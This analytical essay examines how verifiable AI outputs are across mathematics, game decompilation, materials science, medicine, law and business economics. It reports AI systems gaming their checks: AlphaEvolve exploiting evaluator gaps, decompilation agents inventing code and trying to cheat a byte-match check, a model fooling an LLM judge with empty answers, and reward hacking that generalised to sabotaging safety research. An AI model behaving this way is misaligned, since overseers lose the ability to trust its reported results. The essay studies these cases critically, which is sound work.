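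*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the method to a problem about grids of zeros and ones. In its simplest form, the problem is to find the most ones a grid can hold if no four of them form the corners of a rectangle. For a three-by-three grid, the answer is six. A program can confirm a new record with certainty by counting the ones in a proposed grid and checking for rectangles. This check doesn't show that the record is the best possible, which takes a proof.

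Outside mathematics, the score usually measures only part of what people want. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a logistics firm's routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year, and cut by 20% the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage. The system also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next AI chips. The company selected these successes, so they don't show how often the method fails.

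A circuit is a good target for this kind of search because engineers can often prove that it computes the same function as a simpler reference design. A whole chip is much harder to check. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing attempt. The other designs had passed months of simulation and testing, and manufacturing a revised design can cost millions of dollars.

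A slightly wrong evaluator can ruin a search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the evaluator. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, while the evaluator tests it only at certain points. If those points are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, the function −sin²(100π*x*) passes because it is zero at all of them, even though it is negative everywhere else. A random function is unlikely to have this property, but a search that rewards high scores may well find one that does.

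There is also some doubt about how much the AI's search contributes. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None had been compared with a random search that had the same budget. That comparison matters to a firm deciding whether the system is worth buying, but not to someone who just wants a better circle packing, since the packing can be verified however the program found it.

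### Rebuilding a game from its finished program

A compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions and discards most of the names and structure that make the code readable. Hobbyists who want to repair or modify an old game try to reverse the process. In the strictest version, they write new source code, compile it with the original compiler, and compare the result with the original game byte by byte. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game will behave exactly like the old one.

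*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a team of AI agents rebuilding the code of a first-person shooter, before and after they had an automatic check of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. For the first month, three agents rebuilt the code and a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game, which could start, show its menu and load maps.

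The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed some that they considered unnecessary, and replaced simple memory reads with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer let this through because nobody had defined what counted as correct. When a worker left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the comment without checking the original game.

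Heumann then added an automatic pass-or-fail check on each function. The agents tried to cheat the check at first, but by October 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Some of the rest may also be right, since different instructions can do the same job. Heumann estimates that the project's 600 to 700 billion tokens cost about €1,200 with subscriptions and would have cost at least $200,000 without them.

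Source code can compile to a byte-for-byte match of the original program and still be poor. Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games, wants code that a programmer of that era might plausibly have written (quoted in Willison, 2025), and a byte comparison can't test for that. Volunteers also deserve much of the credit for the recent surge in rebuilt games. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) notes that they had spent five or six years on many of these games before AI finished the last part.

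On October 15, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator told users that AI had made the work much faster but broken the community (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The site used to motivate volunteers by showing what percentage of each game they had matched. In the administrator's view, people now spend tokens just to raise the number, and others rush out barely working versions of unfinished projects. The byte comparison is still accurate, but the percentage no longer measures what the volunteers valued.

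### New materials that may not have been new

A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Berkeley, appeared to show that AI could also check its own work in chemistry. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then X-rayed the products. Software compared each X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target.

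In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's diffraction patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

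The ordered and disordered arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a good fit to the ordered target is weak evidence that the sample contains it. By the acceptance formula, a test that passes the disordered compound nearly as often as the ordered one barely helps the chemist determine which is present.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples better and replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make and measure the samples, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new. Chemists can settle whether a material is new with more careful measurements, so materials discovery is fairly verifiable, but in this case the fast automatic check was much worse than the slow human one. Even a correctly identified new compound may be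 useless, and finding out whether it makes a good battery takes far longer.

### Checking a method and checking an answer

Medicine has some of the best evidence that AI works, but most of it is about a method's average accuracy. A doctor also needs to know whether a particular answer is right, which average accuracy can't establish.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women. Half had their mammograms read by two radiologists, the usual practice. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to assign one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have breast cancer. Cancers that appeared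 between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

For every 1,000 women in the trial's AI group, screening found about 6.4 cancers, missed about 1.55 that appeared before the next screening, and gave about 15 healthy women a false alarm. A woman with a suspicious result therefore had about a 30% chance of having cancer, and a woman with a clear result had about a 1 in 630 chance. A radiologist can't tell from the trial which of the 979 clear results are wrong.

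Women with suspicious results have further scans and, if necessary, a biopsy, so each of these results is checked within weeks. Clear results aren't checked until the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

A screening programme can still rely on the trial. The programme has to use some method of reading mammograms, and mistakes by two radiologists are just as hard to spot at the time of reading. If AI misses fewer cancers and causes no more false alarms, the programme should prefer it. But the evidence covers only the method the trial tested. Error rates could differ with a new version of the software, or at a hospital with different patients or scanners.

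The evidence for diagnosis more generally is weaker. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials and 22% for those without. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

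TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams, who were not in the comparison, normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with a Boston hospital to test the system in practice.

In the simulation, the published diagnosis served as an answer key, which a doctor with a new patient doesn't have. Even if the system stays 83% accurate, about one in six of its answers will be wrong, and the wrong answers will probably look much like the right ones. But some diagnoses can be checked with a test. If the system suggests a rare genetic disease, a genetic test may confirm it in a few weeks. The system then only has to suggest the right disease, and a wrong suggestion leads to one unnecessary test. There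 is no such test for conditions that doctors diagnose from symptoms alone, such as most migraines.

### Splitting a legal memo into parts

People can sometimes make a task more checkable by splitting it into parts that can be checked separately. For example, a legal research memo contains several kinds of claims about each case it cites. A database can confirm that the case exists, a text search can confirm that a quotation appears in it, and a citation service can usually show whether a later court overruled it. Someone still has to read the case to judge whether it supports the memo's argument.

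Many of the remaining errors are in the last part. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools that looked up real legal documents before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of the test questions. The tests date from 2024 and current tools are probably better, but looking up real documents did not solve the problem. Some answers cited real cases that did not support their claims.

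Splitting the work helps only as far as someone checks all the important parts. Suppose a memo cites ten real cases, and each has a 5% chance of being misread. The chance that all ten readings are right is about 60%. A lawyer can catch any misreadings by reading the ten cases, which takes much less time than finding them among thousands. But reading those ten won't show whether the memo missed an important case, which the lawyer may also need to know.

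Strategic advice is much harder to split, because its parts make sense only together and the outcome depends on many other things. It also doesn't meet Karpathy's condition that a task be resettable, since a company cannot rerun a year with a different strategy. Judging the adviser's overall record is slow too. If an adviser is right on 60% of yes-or-no decisions, and every decision later gets a clear verdict, it takes about 190 decisions, or 16 years at one a month, to distinguish that record reliably from coin-tossing.

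### Rubrics and AI judges

When no program can score an answer, developers often ask another language model to judge it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. A model judge can also share people's mistakes, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee accuracy.

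Newer judges still accept many wrong answers. In Iyengar's 2026 measurements, one AI judge's vote accepted 51% of the wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Acceptance by such a judge at most doubles the odds that an answer is right. If the generator is right half the time, at most 66% of the answers the judge accepts are right.

A judge does better when it has something to compare the answer with. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests giving the judge information that the generator didn't have, such as an expert's proof of the same theorem. This is practical for training, where developers can prepare the expert answers in advance, but rarely for a new problem.

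A *rubric* replaces one general verdict with a list of specific criteria. For advice on chest pain, it might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for recommending a dangerous drug. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 such criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rubrics, and these models scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than models trained with a judge's overall mark.

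Like the training, the benchmark uses an AI judge with a rubric, so the result shows only that training with rubrics improves scores on rubrics. Nobody measured whether patients would be better off. A rubric also cannot penalize a mistake that its writers didn't think of, and writing ten good criteria for every conversation takes a lot of physicians' time.

Training a model against a judge makes the judge's errors more serious. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller judges. The small judges' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell as the answers began to exploit the small judges' mistakes.

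*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. During one training run, the model stopped solving problems and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote empty openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge often marked as correct even though it had the right answer to compare them with. Some judges even accepted a lone colon. The researchers fixed this flaw by training a judge on empty answers labelled as wrong. But they knew what to fix only because the cheating was so obvious, and a model that learned to write persuasive but mistaken legal advice would be much harder to catch.

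### Cheaper stand-ins for slow tests

Another approach is to predict the result of an expensive test with a cheaper one, as drug companies do with cells and mice. *Janus* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the cheaper test as a program. The system adjusts the program to fit the results of the few real tests already done, and decides whether to keep it based partly on how accurately it ranks those results. The program can improve as more real results arrive.

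*MEMENTO* (2026) uses a similar idea for programs that control an agent. A language model writes several evaluators, each scores the same recorded runs, and a majority vote of AI judges chooses among the evaluators. This requires fewer real results but relies more on the judges. Evaluators that look sensible to a language model may still fail to measure what makes a control program work.

Both approaches have the weakness that Scannell and Bosley identified in drug research. A stand-in that fits past results may fail on new candidates, especially when a generator searches for whatever scores best. Simulation works well for circuits because engineers know the rules circuits follow, but less well for patients and customers, whose behaviour the designer has to guess.

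### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Evidence is mixed on whether training on mathematics and code also makes models better at law, medicine and strategy. If it does, the lack of good checks in those fields would matter less for training.

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from controlled comparisons. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its results in other areas, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often made those results worse. According to Microsoft's data, much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from stronger general-purpose models, which also fits the optimistic view. But those models were trained on much besides mathematics and code, so the improvement may have come from elsewhere.

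The same paper also gives evidence against this. Among more than 20 public models trained for reasoning, most of those that had improved at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other areas. OpenAI reported a similar split in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). People strongly preferred the answers of the company's first reasoning model to those of its predecessor in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in personal writing.

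Bad behavior can also carry over from one kind of work to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model in programming environments where it could cheat the tests. After learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the misbehavior elsewhere.

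These findings are compatible if models mainly carry over a way of working, such as trying several approaches and looking for mistakes. That would help more with a difficult diagnosis, where the facts constrain the answer, than with a personal essay. But most of the controlled experiments used small models, and the companies that train the largest ones rarely disclose enough to tell which training caused which improvement.

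Even complete transfer would only make the advice right more often, and clients would still have no quick way to spot the bad advice.

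## When does it pay a firm to deploy AI that makes mistakes?

A firm gains from an error-prone model if generating and checking an answer, plus the expected loss from errors the check misses, costs less than having a person do the work. Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt and is right 60% of the time, while a worker charges $80 per task and gets 2% of tasks wrong. If each error costs the firm $500, the model without a check costs $201 per task on average and the worker costs $90.

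### The price of an accepted answer

Let *g* be the cost of an attempt, *c* the cost of checking it and *L* the loss from a wrong answer that the checker accepts. As before, *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *a* is the false acceptance rate and *s* is the chance that the checker accepts a given attempt. If the firm retries until the checker accepts an answer, it makes 1/*s* attempts on average, and each task costs

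(*g* + *c*)/*s* + *L* × (1 − *p*)*a*/*s*.

The first term is the cost of all the attempts and checks, including those that end in rejection. The second is the loss multiplied by the chance, given by the acceptance formula, that an accepted answer is wrong.

Now suppose the firm can choose between two checkers. Automated tests cost $0.10 per attempt and accept 1% of wrong answers. A human reviewer costs $40 per attempt and accepts 5% of them. Neither rejects right answers.

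| Method | Attempts and checks | Share of delivered answers that are wrong | Total at $500 per error | Total at $5,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without a check | $1 | 40% | $201 | $2,001 |
| AI with automated tests | $1.82 | 0.7% | $5 | $35 |
| AI with a human reviewer | $66 | 3.2% | $82 | $227 |
| Worker | $80 | 2% | $90 | $180 |

The AI with tests is a better choice than the worker however much an error costs, because it is both cheaper and more accurate. The AI with a reviewer is cheaper than the worker but less accurate, so it is the better choice only if an error costs less than about $1,130.

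The cost of an error also determines which improvement saves more. At $500 per error, halving the reviewer's fee cuts the total from $82 to $50, while using a more careful reviewer who accepts only 2% of wrong answers cuts it to $74. At $5,000 per error, halving the fee brings the total to $195, still more than the worker costs, while the more careful reviewer brings it to $133.

The firm could also have the reviewer check everything that passes the tests. If the tests' errors and the reviewer's are independent, this pays only when an error costs more than about $6,400.

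The $0.10 does not include the cost of writing the tests. If writing them costs $10,000 and each error costs $500, the savings cover that cost after about 120 tasks. Writing tests is therefore usually worthwhile for a firm that does a task thousands of times, but not for one that does it twice.

The cost of generating an answer matters most when checking it is cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $7.09 per task in its evaluation of coding agents. If each attempt costs that much and each error costs $500, the total cost triples to $15 when tests check the answer, but rises only from $82 to $92 when a reviewer does. That $10 increase is still enough to make the AI with a reviewer more expensive than the worker.

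### What review costs in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) estimated these costs for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A task took a human expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, 474 times less than the expert's work.

Most of that advantage disappears once an expert reviews the attempt and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5's work met the standard 39% of the time, so the average cost was $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, which is only 1.18 times cheaper than the expert working alone. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts, using GPT-5 is 1.63 times cheaper. An attempt by GPT-4o was more than 5,000 times cheaper than the expert's work but met the standard only 12.5% of the time, so with review and repeated attempts, using it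 cost almost twice as much as the expert alone.

Better models lower the cost, but only up to a point. At a success rate of 75%, the formula for a single attempt gives $177, and even a perfect model would cost $87 if an expert reviewed everything. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that, because of review time alone, GPT-5 can make these tasks at most 3.6 times faster.

The estimate could be off in either direction. It counts an answer as a failure if the expert's was better, even when the model's was usable. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic.

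Review is expensive, so firms have a strong incentive to drop it. In one comparison in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts using AI took 23% less time than experts working alone, though the interval runs from 5% more time to 46% less. AI without the expert took 87% less time. These figures measure only time, so a firm still has to weigh the savings against the losses from any errors the expert would have caught.

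### How long to keep checking

A reviewer can also stop checking partway through. Lijo models a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Fixing the error takes ten minutes, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. If the chance that an error remains is *q*, another minute of checking has about a *q*/5 chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. The extra minute saves time on average when *q* is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

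A draft is therefore worth about 12 minutes of checking if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. A better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

This assumes that the reviewer knows the model's error rate. To test what happens when the reviewer doesn't, Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so people may behave differently.

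### Catalini, Hui and Wu's four zones

Catalini and colleagues extend the firm's comparison to every task in an economy. Their *cost to automate* rises with a task's complexity and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Their *cost to verify* is

wage × feedback delay / experience,

where the wage and experience are those of the expert who checks the work. The delay raises the cost even if the expert spends only a few minutes checking, because the expert remains responsible until the truth comes out. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years.

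Experience makes checking faster because an expert can often predict a result instead of waiting for it. But an expert's higher wage can outweigh the time saved. If someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times the wage, each check costs twice as much.

A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage, and can afford to verify it if the check costs less than its *verification budget*, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. These two tests divide work into four zones:

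| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Lean proofs belong in the Safe Industrial Zone, because AI can write them cheaply and people need to check only the statements and definitions. Catalini and colleagues use mathematical proofs as an example of "easy verification", where checking a result takes far less effort than understanding how someone found it.

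Routine code belongs there too if its tests cover what the user needs. But a program can pass every test and still have a security hole that nobody discovers for years. Checking for such holes may cost more than the firm will pay, and in that case the program is in the Runaway Risk Zone for security. According to MIT Sloan, AI systems produce more code than any individual can realistically audit, and it often "ships anyway".

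Drug candidates are easy to propose but take years to test, so most of them also fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. The name is misleading here because regulators don't let companies sell drugs that haven't passed trials, so untested candidates wait in a queue instead of reaching patients. A company will pay for trials of the few that seem promising enough, so even a very expensive check can be within its budget.

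Business strategy is in the Pure Tacit Zone because it is too complex to automate cheaply and nobody can tell for years whether a strategy was right. But a model can write a persuasive strategy document for pennies. Catalini and colleagues warn that such work is dangerously easy to fake, and a firm that acts on the document without being able to judge it has moved into the Runaway Risk Zone. The remaining zone, Human Artisan, contains work that is hard for a machine to do but easy for a customer to check, such as fixing a leaking pipe.

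Two more quantities summarize the zones. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. The *measurability gap* is the share that is cheap to automate minus the share that is affordable to verify. Suppose an economy has ten equal tasks. AI can do seven cheaply, people can afford to check five, and four are in both groups. The verifiable share is 40% and the measurability gap is 20%, but 30% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, because AI can do three tasks cheaply that people can't afford to check.

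The gap can therefore understate the danger. If AI could do five of ten tasks cheaply and people could afford to check only the other five, the gap would be zero even though no one could afford to check any of the AI's work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the risk comes from the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone.

Their main prediction is that the gap between the work firms can automate and the work they can afford to check will widen. More computing power makes automation cheaper, while checking still needs experienced people. AI also takes over the routine work that juniors learn from, so fewer of them become experts. Competition will push firms to use AI even where they can't afford to check its work.

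### Does checking have to take human time?

Computers already do a great deal of checking. Independent checkers checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes, and automated tests cost cents to run. Catalini and colleagues answer this objection by counting any measurable check, such as a unit test, as execution. They reserve the word "verification" for whatever nobody has yet learned to measure.

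Under this answer, the claim that verification depends on people is true largely by definition. But a firm needs to know how much unmeasured checking remains, and it can't learn that from a definition.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a formula in which people still have to work out what to ask for, even when checking is automatic and perfect, and this effort doubles when a novel task doubles in size. This seems right for a custom business system, where each new feature needs new decisions. It doesn't fit the Riemann proof, because the statement to be proved would have been the same length if the proof had been twice as long.

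The widening gap is also nearly an assumption of the basic model. Computing power affects only the cost to automate, and human experience affects only the cost to verify, so more computing cannot make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues do consider using AI to check other AI, which gets cheaper as computing grows. But they assume that this kind of checking makes AI drift away from human intentions much faster, because the checker shares the generator's blind spots. They call this effect the *correlation penalty* and set it far above 1.

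The direction of that assumption is reasonable, but the penalty probably varies by task. Iyengar's AI judges shared many errors on mathematics problems but fewer on science questions. The penalty should be tiny for Lean's kernel, which applies fixed rules and is not trained on the generator's data.

The model also has no false acceptance rate. In the model, a task counts as verifiable if the firm can afford the check. But in the worked example, when an error cost $5,000, a firm that could afford the $40 reviewer could still do worse with the AI and reviewer than with the worker.

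The prediction about juniors depends on a simple equation in which expertise comes from routine work and deliberate practice and fades over time. If people spend six hours a week on routine work and two on practice, and AI takes over the routine work, they need eight hours of practice to maintain their expertise. This assumes that an hour of simulated practice teaches as much as an hour of real work. It may teach more, since a trainee can see a year's worth of rare failures in a week, or less if the simulator leaves out important failures.

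Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* fairly describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations. The four zones are a useful way for a firm to sort its work, but the forecast takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given, and the paper illustrates it with hypothetical curves instead of fitting it to data.

### Is judgment scarcer than checking?

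Another group of economists thinks the scarce input is human judgment. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats AI as a technology that improves prediction. People still have to work out how good or bad each outcome would be, which the paper calls judgment. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes this *payoff judgment*, knowing which action to take in a given situation, from *opportunity judgment*, noticing that something could be improved.

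In the simplest version of the model, a worker improves a product in rounds. In each round the worker notices a possible improvement with probability *γ*, and the process ends when the worker fails to notice one. If each improvement is worth *M*, the expected total value is *γM*/(1 − *γ*), or 9*M* when *γ* is 0.9.

A fully automated system relies on judgment that people specified in advance, which will sometimes be wrong for the case at hand. Agrawal and colleagues call the resulting loss the *flexibility gap*. If the gap reduces the chance of noticing an improvement by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.81, the expected total falls by more than half, to 4.3*M*, because one missed opportunity ends the process.

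The paper concludes that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they make a person with good judgment more productive. But the calculation assumes that only the person's tools improve. If the same advance in AI also improves the automated system, or lets it notice opportunities almost as well as a person, the effect could disappear.

Catalini and colleagues expect it to, because they think AI will keep learning to make judgments that now need people. They also point out that someone who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred.

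The two theories fit different kinds of work. The $5 task in the worked example needed judgment too, since someone had to decide that it was worth doing and that an error would cost $500, but the firm made those decisions once and could apply them to thousands of tasks. An architect designing a house makes new decisions in every room, so Agrawal and colleagues' theory fits better. Catalini and colleagues' theory fits a manager who could easily judge any one of the thousand contracts that arrived this morning, but not all of them.

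### When someone else pays for the mistake

So far the firm has paid for all of its errors. Suppose instead that an error does $5,000 of damage, of which the firm pays only $500 and customers bear the rest, and that no automated tests exist for the task. The firm will choose the AI with a reviewer, which costs it $82, over the worker, who costs it $90. But when customers' losses are included, the AI with a reviewer costs $227 and the worker costs $180.

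If the firm pays only $100 per error, its cheapest option is to drop the reviewer as well. The unchecked AI then costs the firm $41 per task, compared with $69 for the AI with a reviewer and $82 for the worker. The total cost to everyone, including the firm, is $2,001 per task.

The same thing can happen inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In the paper's standard example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task by hand takes 2 points off the worker's payoff, and the employer counts 30% of that against its own. On average, the worker then does better by delegating without a check than by doing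 the task by hand (3.1 points compared with 2.5), but the employer does worse (4.9 compared with 6.9).

Workers who are good at spotting AI errors would delegate a task and check the result, while those who are bad at it would delegate without checking, even if they accurately estimate the AI's error rate. Small differences in checking skill can therefore cause sudden changes in behaviour, and better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employers because they are tempted to stop doing the task themselves.

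Liability law can correct the firm's choice by making the firm pay for the full damage. In Catalini and colleagues' model, higher liability raises the verification budget, which moves some tasks out of the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues also argue that firms check too little partly because their competitors share the benefit of the tools and safety lessons that checking produces.

A *warranty*, a seller's promise to pay for errors, does something similar by contract. Buyers can also learn something about the seller's checks from it. Covering $5,000 errors costs about $33 per task for the AI with tests and $161 for the AI with a reviewer, so a seller with poor checks can't offer the same warranty at the same price.

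Insurance can spread the loss from an AI's mistakes. If the insurer can see how a firm checks its work, it can charge careful firms less, which gives them a reason to stay careful. Otherwise it has to charge every firm the same, which drives away the careful firms and leaves it with the careless ones. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent. Getting the insurance required more checking, because ElevenLabs had to have the agent certified through simulated attacks that gave insurers an estimate of the risk.

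Insurance can replace some checking when errors are small, frequent and easy to compensate. For example, a shop might reasonably let an AI agent approve $20 refunds and insure against the wrong ones. Insurance is less useful when money does little to make up for the harm, as with a fatal dose of medicine, or when the error is discovered after the insurer has gone out of business.

Insurers also face the risk that firms using the same model will all have losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and have their losses together, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion.

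Insurers also need to know how often a model fails, and measuring that means paying for checks. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85%. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000, and a new version of the model may require a new round of checks.

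## Has AI been deployed first where its work is easiest to check?

AI has only partly been deployed first where its work is easiest to check. Programming, the top use of Anthropic's models, has automatic checks that take little effort. But people also use AI heavily for explanations and advice that they often can't check, and they use it less than economists predicted for clerical work, much of which is easy to check. Nobody seems to have rated tasks for verifiability alone and compared the ratings with how many people use AI for each task.

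### What would count for or against it

The deployment claim is that people can use AI more safely where a check catches its errors. If this is true, we would expect more people to use AI for the easier to check of two tasks it does equally well. We would also expect people to hand over more of the work, and review less of it themselves, where there is a good automatic check. Wide use of AI where errors do serious harm and nobody can catch them would be evidence against the claim, as would slow uptake of AI for work that it does well and a program can check.

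The claim is easy to protect from such evidence by defining "check" loosely. If a glance at an email counts, almost every use of AI is verifiable. For a fair test, researchers have to rate the tasks for ease of checking before they see the adoption figures. They also have to distinguish using AI from relying on it, since a lawyer who asks a model for a draft and then rewrites every line has used AI without relying on it.

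The training claim, that AI learns checkable tasks more easily, predicts much the same pattern for a different reason. Programmers may accept code without testing it because the model is good at programming, and the model may be good because its developer used tests to train it. High adoption in programming therefore doesn't show that programmers check the model's code.

### Which work people use AI for

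The most detailed US figures come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 14,000 employed adults in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each person saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, picked the ones they did, and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

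Adoption was highest in management and professional jobs, especially in business, finance and computing, and for tasks such as data analysis and writing. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks that people do by hand or face to face. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no task had a rate above 70%.

AI companies' logs cover far more use but are less reliable, because the software that sorts conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's job. It classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, although only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which the standard list of tasks includes editing. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, the correlation between any two of the four sources was at most 0.4. Logs also give more weight to heavy users and exclude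 non-users.

Coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Other uses are growing, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, but this count leaves out Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers.

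### Does a checkable job get more AI?

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) is the closest thing to a verifiability rating for the whole economy. They had a language model rate 17,951 work tasks on how feasible it would be to train an AI to do them by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. The rest were rated on eight traits, including how objectively the result can be verified, how quickly feedback arrives and whether a computer can simulate the setting.

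Computer and mathematical jobs averaged 56 out of 100, office and administrative jobs 53, business and financial jobs 50, and construction jobs 8. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built the index to show where AI may improve next, not to explain adoption, but we can roughly compare it with the survey. Computing, business and finance rank near the top of both, and manual work near the bottom. That agreement is weak evidence for the thesis, because 44% of the tasks scored zero just for being physical, and any plausible theory of chatbot use would predict less use in manual jobs than in office jobs.

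The match is worse among desk jobs. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks have the three highest scores, yet Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers tend to use AI less than older measures of AI exposure predicted. They suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and face rules about private data. Another possible reason is that ordinary software, such as payroll programs that calculate tax, took over the easiest part of the work long ago and left less for language models to add. Karpathy noted that bookkeeping was among the jobs whose rules programmers could write down in the 1980s.

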